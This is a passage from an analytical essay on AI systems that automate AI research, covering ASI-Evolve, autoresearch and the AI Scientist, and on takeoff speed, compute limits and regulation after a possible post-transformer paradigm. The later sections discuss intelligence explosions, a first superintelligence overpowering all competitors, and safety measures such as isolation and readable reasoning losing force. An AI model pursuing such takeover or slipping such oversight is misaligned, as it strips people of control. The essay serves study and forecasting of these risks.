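ASI-Evolve, a later system from the same group, applies a similar loop to other parts of AI development. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) lists attention layers among the system's results, but these come from the ASI-Arch search, with the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and final scores, so they are not an independent replication. The ASI-Evolve paper gives 100 billion training tokens for the final test, while the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion. The lower figure fits the rest of the ASI-Arch paper, in which 2,000 training steps process a billion tokens and the final test takes 30,000 steps.

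The new work includes a search for better reinforcement learning algorithms for LLMs. The baseline was GRPO, a widely used method for RLVR. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more probable. If one of four answers is correct, its *A* is about 1.7 and each of the others has an *A* of about −0.6.

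Over 300 rounds, ASI-Evolve found ten algorithms that beat GRPO when training a 4-billion-parameter model. Three of them also beat it across all the subjects tested with a 14-billion-parameter model. The best raised the score on one set of competition problems from 67.5 to 80.0, and on another from 20.0 to 31.7. Both sets are small. The first seems to have 40 problems, so a gain of 12.5 points would mean five more problems solved. On a set of 500 easier problems, the gain was 3.6 points.

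One of the successful algorithms replaces the comparison with the group's mean by comparisons between pairs. For each answer, it takes the difference in reward from every other answer, applies the tanh function (which limits large differences) and averages the results. But when rewards can only be 0 or 1, tanh has nothing to limit. A correct answer among *n*, of which *s* are correct, then gets

$$\tanh(1)\,\frac{n-s}{n-1} = \tanh(1)\,\frac{n}{n-1}\,\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r)\big)$$

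and the same equation holds for wrong answers with *r* = 0. So for tasks that a checker marks simply right or wrong, the pairwise comparison amounts to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant. Researchers had already proposed dropping that division in 2025. The algorithm has other changes that may explain its success, such as randomly ignoring some of the most influential tokens. Still, an idea can look new in an AI system's description and turn out to be an old one in different notation.

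ASI-Evolve also wrote instructions for cleaning training text. An LLM guided this search by scoring 50 pairs of original and cleaned documents for each set of instructions. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on the original text and on two cleaned versions. The average score on 18 benchmarks was 40.17 with the original text, 41.20 with the weaker instructions and 44.13 with the better ones. Four multiple-choice benchmarks account for 88% of the gain from 40.17 to 44.13. On MMLU, the best known of the four, the score rose from 27.5 to 46.1, compared with 25 for random guessing. The cleaned text may therefore have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions as well as what the answers are. The instructions remove duplicates, leftover web code and similar noise, which data engineers have done for years.

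### Seven hundred edits to one file

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is much simpler. It has three files, according to the website Garry's List. One prepares the data and never changes, one holds a person's instructions, and one contains the model and training loop in about 630 lines that an LLM agent can edit freely. The agent makes a change, trains a small model, and keeps the change if the prediction error on held-out text falls.

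Karpathy ran an AI agent for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those changes also cut the time a 24-layer version needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, even though a very good engineer had already tuned the code. The improvement at 24 layers makes it unlikely that the 20 changes were just the luckiest of 700.

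Garry's List describes a shorter run that kept 15 out of 83 changes. Most of the changes it lists are to settings. The agent halved the amount of text per update, raised two learning rates and shortened the stretch of text that some attention layers can see. adlrocha's *Auto-research* gives a slightly more interesting example, in which the agent noticed that nothing in the code limited the size of one group of weights.

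These changes are minor, but they add up quickly. The lowest estimates put progress in learning algorithms at 24% to 30% a year. At that rate, an efficiency gain of this size takes about half a year, and the agent found it in two days. It couldn't repeat this every two days, since the easiest improvements to one file soon run out. Still, the result suggests that agents can already speed up progress that consists of many small changes.

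### Whole papers

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, has far more freedom. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposes ideas within a field, searches the literature for similar work, writes code, runs experiments and produces a complete paper. Clune is one of the senior researchers.

To test their AI system, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organizers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. It reported a negative result, as the workshop was about ideas that hadn't worked. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three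 papers was good enough for the main conference. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage but didn't edit them.

An automated reviewer rated the papers higher when the system used newer LLMs or more compute. This reviewer agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, but it makes different mistakes. Among 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, it approved 52%, while human reviewers approved 17%. A system that generated thousands of papers and kept the ones its own reviewer approved would keep a lot of bad ones. Lu and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas and faulty experiments among the common problems, and say it isn't clear whether such systems can make "great conceptual leaps".

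| System | What it can change | What it tries to improve | Evidence at larger scale | What a textbook would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | The loss, in the form of a network | Performance in games | Works in larger agents and new games | The learning rule |
| ASI-Arch | One attention layer | Loss, benchmarks and an LLM's rating | Smaller gain on new benchmarks at 1.3 billion parameters | A component |
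| ASI-Evolve (reinforcement learning) | How rewards become updates | Accuracy and an LLM's rating | Three of ten algorithms at 14 billion parameters | A formula |
| Autoresearch | One training file | Prediction error | Gain also at 24 layers | A few numbers |
| The AI Scientist | Topic, method and experiments | Quality of the research, as reviewers see it | None | Nothing yet |

The AI systems with the most freedom have discovered the least. DiscoRL, which works in the most carefully constructed search space, produced the most original result, while the AI Scientist, which can choose its own subject, wrote a modest paper about an idea that failed. This may be because the freer systems rely on LLMs, which start from what people have already written. It may also be because DiscoRL gets exact information on how to improve its learning rule, whereas a system that writes papers gets a reviewer's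 score. Stronger LLMs might rely less on existing ideas, but the lack of precise feedback could remain.

### Research agents in 2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents on questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two questions are a very small sample, but the combination of good engineering and poor research matches the AI Scientist's record.

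*Beyond hill climbing*, from the investment firm publication Air Street Press, similarly reports that when agents and human experts work on the same open problems, the agents improve quickly at first and then stall, while the people keep improving. It attributes this to the agents being good at varying and combining known methods but weak at exploring unfamiliar ones. It also gives a reason for optimism, which is that LLMs have read across more fields than any scientist and so might connect ideas that no specialist would think of together.

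The leading companies' figures sound much more impressive, but they are self-reported and mostly measure work rather than discoveries. Anthropic says that Claude sped up a piece of training code about 52-fold. A gain that large means the original code, unlike nanochat, had a lot of room for improvement, and code can run faster without a change to its algorithm. Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings.

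Even if the 26% is accurate and that share of the work takes no human time, output per person rises by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, assuming people do the rest at the old speed. This fits Anthropic's finding that it hasn't seen a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such an intern could quickly test a new learning algorithm once somebody had proposed it, but only OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher planned for March 2028, is supposed to propose algorithms itself.

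### From small gains to a new paradigm

A search with many attempts finds apparent winners even when no design is better than the baseline. This is one reason for caution about concluding that future systems will find a better paradigm because today's find better layers. If 1,773 designs were all as good as the baseline, and chance typically shifted each score by one point, the best would seem to win by about 3.4 points. Retesting the winners on new data removes most of this error, which is why the drop on new benchmarks matters for ASI-Arch.

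The opposite mistake, rejecting a change that would help only in combination with another, is harder to correct. A search that keeps only improvements can't reach a better design if the score has to fall first. Consider a translation network from 2016 that uses both recurrence and attention. If an agent removes the recurrence, the network loses track of word order, which attention alone doesn't represent, so the score falls and the agent undoes the change. If the agent instead adds a code for each word's position, the score barely improves, because the recurrent part already tracks order. Both changes are needed to get to the transformer. *Autoresearch* tests one change at a time and would probably keep neither.

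Scale adds to the difficulty, because a method whose advantage grows with compute can do worse than its rivals in every small test. A search could allow for this by training each design at two or three sizes and favouring those that improve fastest with size. ASI-Arch uses three sizes, but a design must pass at one size before it is tested at the next, so one that fails at 20 million parameters is never tested at 340 million. Measuring growth for every design would take much more compute, since a run at the middle size, 340 million, takes 17 times as much as a run at 20 million on the same text.

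These are weaknesses of particular searches, and better ones could avoid them. An LLM that has learned why attention needs position codes can make both changes at once, while a blind search would do so only by luck. The harder problem is that good ideas look much like bad ones early on. Researchers persist with some ideas for years because they have a theory of why those ideas should work. None of the systems above has been shown to persist with a poorly performing idea for that kind of reason and turn out to be right.

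Byrnes's view that LLMs will remain research tools fits this record fairly well. In ASI-Arch, the LLMs recombined ideas from papers and earlier runs, and people chose the problem, the baseline and the score. One reply is that the transformer also recombined known ideas. If its successor does too, a system that can test combinations continuously may be well suited to finding it. This reply is much weaker for the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, since nobody knows whether its parts are in the literature.

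Another reply is that the record is out of date. ASI-Arch's main search used LLMs from early 2025, and by late 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. Byrnes would point out that mathematics has proof checkers. AI research has a similar automatic check in prediction error, but it is less reliable than a proof checker because a good algorithm can score badly when the experiment is too small. Better LLMs will therefore help most with algorithms whose advantage shows up in small experiments.

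DiscoRL suggests a third reply, that the discovery may not need an LLM researcher at all. An LLM could instead write the search space and leave the search to gradient descent. This would combine the strengths of both systems and require much less originality from the LLM than inventing the algorithm.

### Could a model from before 2017 have found the transformer?

A direct test of premise 2 would be to train an LLM only on text from before June 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, and see whether it comes up with the transformer. Demis Hassabis has suggested a similar test for physics, in which a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. An advantage of the transformer test is that the model could run the experiments. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours on eight GPUs, using about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations,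 so an agent could make thousands of attempts.

The instructions would have to be neutral, such as "improve this translation system", because a hint like "try removing the recurrence" would give away much of the answer. A judge who knows about transformers might also recognize one in a vague proposal, so the model should count as succeeding only if its own code clearly beats the best system of early 2017. Counting the failures would be equally important, because a model that finds the transformer once in 10,000 confident proposals is useful only if a test that takes fewer resources than a full experiment can pick out the right one.

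Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Web pages often carry the wrong date, and people edit old pages. Developers also use newer LLMs to write practice tasks and example answers, which could pass on ideas from after 2017 without anybody noticing. The model would itself be a transformer, but its weights wouldn't give it access to its own design. Researchers at the University of Zurich have already trained 4-billion-parameter models for historical research, using only text from before a cut-off date, either 1913 or one of several later dates. A model that could do AI research would have to be much stronger, and somebody would have to pay for a large training run to produce a deliberately outdated model.

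A success would also need careful interpretation, because the literature of early 2017 already contained the transformer's main parts. A month before the transformer, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with convolutions. Finding the transformer from that literature would show that an LLM can combine existing ideas in a very valuable way. Moving the date back to early 2014 would make the test much harder, since the model would also have to invent attention for translation. If LLMs passed the first test and failed the second, we would expect them to find a successor to the transformer whose parts are already published, but not one that needs a new concept.

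The same test can also use results that don't exist yet, which avoids the problem of leaks. A developer could have an AI system propose new learning algorithms, record its predictions of how each will perform at a hundred times the compute, and then train a random sample at that scale. Even if none of the proposals turned out to be revolutionary, the results would show whether the system can recognize a good algorithm from small experiments, which the search for a new paradigm depends on.

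## What a discovery would change for transformer-based paths

The effects of a far more efficient algorithm would depend on when it was found and who found it. Transformer-based systems might reach superintelligence first and then redesign themselves. They might fall short of superintelligence but still become capable enough at research to find a replacement for the transformer. People might find the new algorithm before any AI system could. Or progress with transformers might stall, with nothing to replace them for a long time.

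### Four orders of events

The best-known scenario in which transformers reach general intelligence first is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. As Reed summarizes it, fully automated coding leads within a year to AI that is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. That AI could then find a more efficient algorithm and use it to train its successor. Researchers call this self-reinforcing process, in which AI systems build better AI researchers, an intelligence explosion. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper about it on 28 September 2026, so people inside the leading companies take the idea seriously.

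If events go this way, we should first see transformers match the best experts at work that no program can grade, such as running a company or choosing a research direction. They should also keep improving at an unfamiliar subject over months. The new algorithm might attract little notice, because AI would already be superhuman when it arrived.

In a June 2025 comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered the case where general AI arrives before 2035. He thought it "maybe like 65% likely" that LLMs will have basically scaled up to it, or to full automation of AI research, and will have been the key paradigm. He includes LLMs with a lot of reinforcement learning on top in that paradigm. But he gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaling LLMs, and said he was even more confused about that figure.

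If Greenblatt's two estimates refer to the same conditions, the difference between them implies about a 35% chance that LLMs automate AI research but don't themselves scale to superintelligence. Some of those futures contain a heavily modified transformer rather than a new paradigm, so 35% is an upper bound on the chance that this automated research replaces the transformer. Still, it is about as large as the chance he gives to scaling alone.

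If OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 succeeds, that would make it much more plausible for transformers to discover a more efficient algorithm. Before such a discovery, AI systems should already be proposing learning algorithms that keep their advantage at a hundred times the compute of the original experiment. They should also be able to come up with the transformer when given only the literature up to early 2017. They would still be failing at something important, since otherwise nobody would need a replacement.

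Reed doubts that AI researchers confined to a data center could find a better algorithm for continual learning. To choose between two candidates, they would need a large and varied set of problems to test them on. Reed thinks a data center has no such set, though evolution did. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard coding test. An AI researcher that relies only on such tests might pick the algorithm that is best at passing them. This seems a stronger objection to learning business skills in isolation than to finding a more sample-efficient algorithm, because researchers can measure how fast a system learns a new language, a game or a branch of mathematics without running a business.

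Byrnes expects human researchers to make the discovery. In June 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He defends the early end of that range by arguing that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Much of that time, he says, was spent building data centers and training engineers, which the next paradigm won't have to wait for.

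He thinks we would see almost nothing beforehand. He compares early versions of the future algorithm to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that performs best on a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but that most people ignore. The early versions might have profitable uses in robotics. The best sign would be a small system that learned much more than a transformer from the same experience, but many ideas that look good in small experiments never lead to anything useful.

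The remaining possibility is that progress stalls. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, argues that current methods allow unlimited progress only on tasks that are easy to verify. AI research may be one of those tasks, but automating it just speeds up the kind of improvement that researchers already make. If that kind of improvement can't lead to superintelligence, automation only makes it reach its limit sooner.

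A commenter on Byrnes's post saw no compelling reason to expect another algorithm within five or ten years if transformers stalled, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for a long time. Another replied that experiments at the right scale have only recently become affordable. By that commenter's rough figures, the compute of a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Cheaper experiments make a long gap less likely, but they only help researchers who have some idea what to try.

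If progress were about to stall, each tenfold increase in compute would likely add less than the last to performance on long, unfamiliar tasks, and developers would likely start cancelling data centers. So far, the 2026 results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a stall is not close.

Replacing the transformer after years of successful scaling could be more disruptive than replacing it early, if the new algorithm's advantage grows with scale. Forethought points out that an algorithm of this kind that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later, when developers could train with more compute.

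### How little work Byrnes expects to remain

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. Byrnes measures a slightly different period, which starts when the new paradigm first does something impressive that looks like a step towards general intelligence. He thinks reaching superintelligence from that point will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress, more than 30,000 times his upper estimate. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest Byrnes expects this period to last.

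Many people assume that such a sudden takeoff requires AI that improves itself. Byrnes explains why his doesn't with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

The speed of AI progress can be modeled as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving AI, divided by recalcitrance, how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance rises steeply, but effort rises faster because AI systems do the research. If recalcitrance goes up tenfold and effort a hundredfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Byrnes expects a change of paradigm to make AI much easier to improve. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth and the same few people keep working at the same pace, progress also becomes ten times as fast. AI that could do excellent research would appear along the way, but it would only shorten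 a period that was already short.

Byrnes thinks little work would remain before superintelligence, mainly because a system with the simple core of intelligence could learn new fields without further research by its developers. He also argues that the new paradigm would gain its abilities differently from LLMs. An LLM can immediately reproduce much of what it has read from experts, but then has trouble going further. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding without imitating text, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go from random play. On his account, AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and very little more to go far beyond it. He thinks anything that kept a brain-like system from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing useful intellectual work.

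Once such a system works, its developers can make many obvious improvements, such as enlarging it, running it faster, copying it, merging what the copies have learned and giving it more intellectual curiosity than most people have. If they get stuck, he expects some 100,000 neuroscience papers to become useful at once, because a general theory of the brain would explain what all the details recorded in them are for.

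Training might not slow them down much either. Byrnes expects a run from random weights to an adult level of ability to take a couple of weeks. He doesn't rule out that a single run will be the first to pass both his thresholds, going from irrelevant to superintelligent within the same week. The resulting system might need a day to study a subject missing from its training, but it would then know the subject better than any human expert.

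Part of this suddenness comes from when Byrnes starts counting. He says a new paradigm will get little attention until it can do things that LLMs can't, and LLMs can do a lot. The better LLMs become, the later the new paradigm reaches that point, and the less it then has to improve to become superintelligent. So his two-year estimate could be right even if the algorithm had already improved slowly for a decade in systems that nobody outside a small field cared about.

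### The case for a slower transition

Greenblatt replies to Byrnes that bad versions of a technology usually come before good ones. Early versions of the new paradigm would be inefficient, and developers might combine them with LLMs, which would spread the change over a longer period. Developers would also run the early versions on very large clusters. Greenblatt expects someone to use these systems to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

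Byrnes asks what could slow progress once the paradigm has done something impressive, and Greenblatt answers that it might still be inefficient. The first useful version might beat top experts at particular tasks but need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match them overall. Greenblatt thinks reaching the brain's efficiency would then take a good deal of research. He also thinks developers could get useful results earlier by adding more imitation than brains use. Byrnes replies that a person who reflexively repeated what others said would learn less. That may be true of repetition, but it doesn't rule out using an LLM as a teacher, a source of practice problems or a tool that the new system consults.

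They disagree about games too. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range, and some reached a respectable level by imitating people. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. How big an obstacle that is depends on how much spare compute a developer has.

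For general intelligence, much depends on how fast ability grows with compute. Greenblatt (2025) asks in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* what further scaling brings once AI matches top humans. In his comments on Byrnes's post, he expects each tenfold increase in compute at that point to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test). He guesses that making a brain ten times as large would add 4. He places a skilled person 2 standard deviations above the median and something strongly superhuman at about 7.5, a gap of 5.5. Closing that gap would take about 24 times as much compute at 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and about 38,000 times as much at 1.2. Better algorithms can supply part of that increase, because his measure, effective compute, counts them as well as chips. But the difference between the two rates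 is enough to make Byrnes's takeoff much slower.

Greenblatt puts about a 3% chance on the pure version of Byrnes's story, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. He puts about a 10% chance on a sudden jump, worth at least two years of normal progress, happening before AI fully automates AI research, and about 20% on one happening at any time before AI becomes wildly superhuman. He expects takeoff to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

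Reed also argues that neither chips nor better algorithms would make up for missing training data. A model trained on writing about a task hasn't practised the task, and he compares this usual approach to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For most jobs, no record of the steps exists, and even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that nobody has collected. He argues that simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator can't predict what millions of customers will want before they choose. When he played a 12-hour board game, plans he had made alone over weeks failed within minutes.

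If Reed is right, even a perfect learning algorithm would have to learn by doing real work. But it would need much less of that work than an LLM does, and many copies could work in parallel and share what they learned. So his argument gives a good reason to expect delay in fields where results come slowly, such as medicine and business, but less reason to expect it in mathematics or software.

### What existing chips could run

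Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives the main reason to expect a faster transition than the last one. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. Alexander therefore expects progress to resume where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate. This would be more gradual than the explosion Byrnes describes, but without a long pause.

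Suppose one of those companies has a cluster of 100,000 H200s, which would need roughly 150 megawatts of power. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* puts an H200 at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. The cluster therefore does 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The table shows how many copies it could run at human speed, and how long it would take to run the compute of one lifetime (10<sup>9</sup> seconds).

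| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Copies at human speed | Time to run one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 million | 2 minutes |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | one, at a tenth of human speed | about 300 years |

As the estimate rises from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, the number of copies falls by a factor of 10,000, from the population of a large city to the staff of one company. All the figures assume the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is typical of large training runs, the central estimate gives 40,000 copies. The training times also assume developers can split the work across all the chips, but a system that learns from experience has to do some steps in order.

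Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. If each copy has to store its own 100 terabytes of synapses, the whole cluster has room for only 141 copies. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so reading all 100 terabytes once a second would tie up 21 chips per copy and limit the cluster to about 4,800 copies. Both limits mostly disappear if the copies share one set of weights and each stores only a small change, as with LoRAs, or if Byrnes is right that a brain's knowledge fits into 12.5 gigabytes.

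Byrnes expects that by the time general AI exists, the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of copies of it at human speed. Running 100 million copies would take 100 million H200s at the central estimate, or 10 million at Byrnes's maximum of 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per copy.

The speed of a takeoff depends more on self-improvement if more research remains to be done. If 100,000 copies did research around the clock, at 2,000 hours to a person-year, they would finish Byrnes's 30 person-years in 36 minutes. A million person-years, the low end of what he attributes to *AI 2027*, would take them 2.3 years. Experiments would lengthen both times, since research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. But even if Byrnes is badly wrong about how little research remains, a large automated workforce could still do much of it within a few years.

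Suppose that a human becomes skilled using one lifetime of compute, at the central estimate. At Greenblatt's two rates, this cluster would take about three days to train with 24 times that much compute, or 12 years to train with 38,000 times as much. In the second case, the developer would need many more chips or much better algorithms, and other people would have time to notice.

### Rules that count operations

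Many proposals for regulating AI rely on the fact that training a leading LLM takes a huge data center, which is hard to hide. One proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Byrnes's guess for training human-level AI is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, one-fiftieth of the limit. Carlsmith's central estimate for a lifetime of brain computation equals the limit, and his higher estimate, 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, gives a total a hundred times the limit. So whether this rule would stop a brain-like system depends on how much computation the brain does, which neuroscientists don't yet know.

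If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people around the world would be able to train a superintelligence. A few H100s are inexpensive by industry standards and nearly impossible to track. He still thinks it would be slightly useful for governments to know where the large data centers are and what they run. But he doesn't think governments can stop researchers from publishing experiments with small models. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

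Such rules would have a better chance of working in a slower transition. If the first useful version needs a very large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, inspectors could find it and would have perhaps a year or more before smaller groups could reproduce it. But they would have to know what to look for, and a rule written for LLMs might not cover a system that trains on no text and never stops learning.

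Forethought shows that the treaty's unpopular ban on research is less necessary if efficiency gains depend on scale. The treaty's drafters want the ban because they assume that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a system that now takes as much compute as GPT-4 (2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations) would fit under the treaty's training limit in less than three years. But if most past gains came from scaling up, efficiency improves more slowly when compute is fixed. If efficiency doubled about every 13 months, as Forethought estimates, the system would take nearly five years to fit under the limit, and much longer if the estimate left out the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

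The same reasoning counts against letting compute grow while holding back algorithms. The *AI 2040* proposal would let training runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>32</sup> by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to be difficult, because larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice and may make some algorithms testable for the first time.

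Byrnes criticizes campaigns against AI as well as laws. Public opposition to AI is mostly opposition to LLMs, so researchers who want to replace LLMs can easily agree with it. These researchers often describe their own work as more controllable, robust or interpretable. Byrnes thinks most of them are sincere but are doing the most dangerous research of all.

### Safety methods made for LLMs

Some of today's safety methods depend on features of LLMs that a successor might lack. Developers can read an LLM's chain of reasoning because it consists of ordinary words, even if those words don't always reflect what the model is doing. An LLM also picks up human concepts and habits from the text it imitates, which developers can build on when they train it to be helpful. A system that learned mainly from its own experience might think in a form nobody could read, and its motives would depend much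 more on the rewards its designers chose.

Tests would also go out of date. Developers now test a model before release and can assume that its weights won't change afterward. A system that keeps learning may fail a task on Monday and master it by Friday, so a test would show only what it could do at the time. This already applies in a small way to LLMs with memory, and would apply to any transformer that updates its weights while working.

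Byrnes is especially doubtful about the plan to have AI systems do safety research just before superintelligence arrives. He thinks that by the time new-paradigm AI could contribute, inventing superintelligence would need only a bit more trial and error, while making it safe would still need difficult conceptual work. He has no objection to using LLMs for safety research before then. Transformers good enough to discover the new paradigm should also be good enough to help study its dangers, provided that people give them time. If a transformer is already superintelligent when it designs its successor, the successor's safety depends on whether people can trust the transformer.

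Other safety methods should carry over better. Isolating a system from the internet, limiting its permissions and protecting its weights from theft don't require it to be an LLM. Greenblatt says most of his safety work assumes little about the paradigm, except that people can train the AI and that takeoff is fairly slow. Byrnes wants people to prepare tests in isolated environments before the new paradigm looks important. He also studies how the brain produces human motives, since brain-like AI is the only kind of future AI whose workings researchers can already examine in nature.

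There could be very little time to use any of this. Byrnes doubts that developers will release a new-paradigm system before it is superintelligent, because they would need few chips and therefore little revenue, and an engineer would achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. In that case, the public would have no weaker version to learn from. He thinks deliberate caution could add months at best, and only if one group was well ahead and kept the algorithm secret. He also expects that the first superintelligence could overpower all its competitors, since nobody would yet have closed the security holes or taken the business opportunities that only a superintelligence could exploit. Greenblatt's slower transition would give other developers and governments a chance to respond with AI of similar ability.

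### What would keep its value

If intelligence turns out to need little compute, a company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers could benefit. Suppose an H200 rents for $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 a year. If it can do the work of one skilled person around the clock, it does 4.4 working years a year, at $5,000 each. An employer who would otherwise pay $100,000 for each working year could afford ten times the rent and still save half. In his newsletter, Clark discusses an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that compute might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, as demand from AI raises the price of chips.

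But if the brain's rate is 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the worker needs 100 chips and costs $500,000 per working year. The new algorithm would then compete only with very well-paid people until it became more efficient, and chip prices would have little room to rise.

How long chip prices could stay high also depends on how much systems gain from scale. If extra compute makes each system more capable, developers will want as much as they can get, and the owners of large clusters will keep their lead. If extra compute only allows more copies of the same system to run, each new copy will be worth a little less than the last, and chip prices should fall once the most valuable jobs are done. A small company with a few hundred GPUs could then compete on the quality of its systems, though not on how many it can run. In either case, chips designed very narrowly for transformers would lose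 value if the new algorithm needed different operations.

The weights of existing LLMs would probably lose value faster than the chips, because a new algorithm would start from random weights. The old models might still be worth keeping to help train new ones or as reference works. Private records of real work could become more valuable. Reed thinks that companies and governments with such data have more power over AI developers than they realize, and mentions that Ukraine already uses this power. A much more sample-efficient algorithm would need fewer of these records for each skill, but it could also learn from collections too small to be useful to an LLM, such as the files of a single hospital department.
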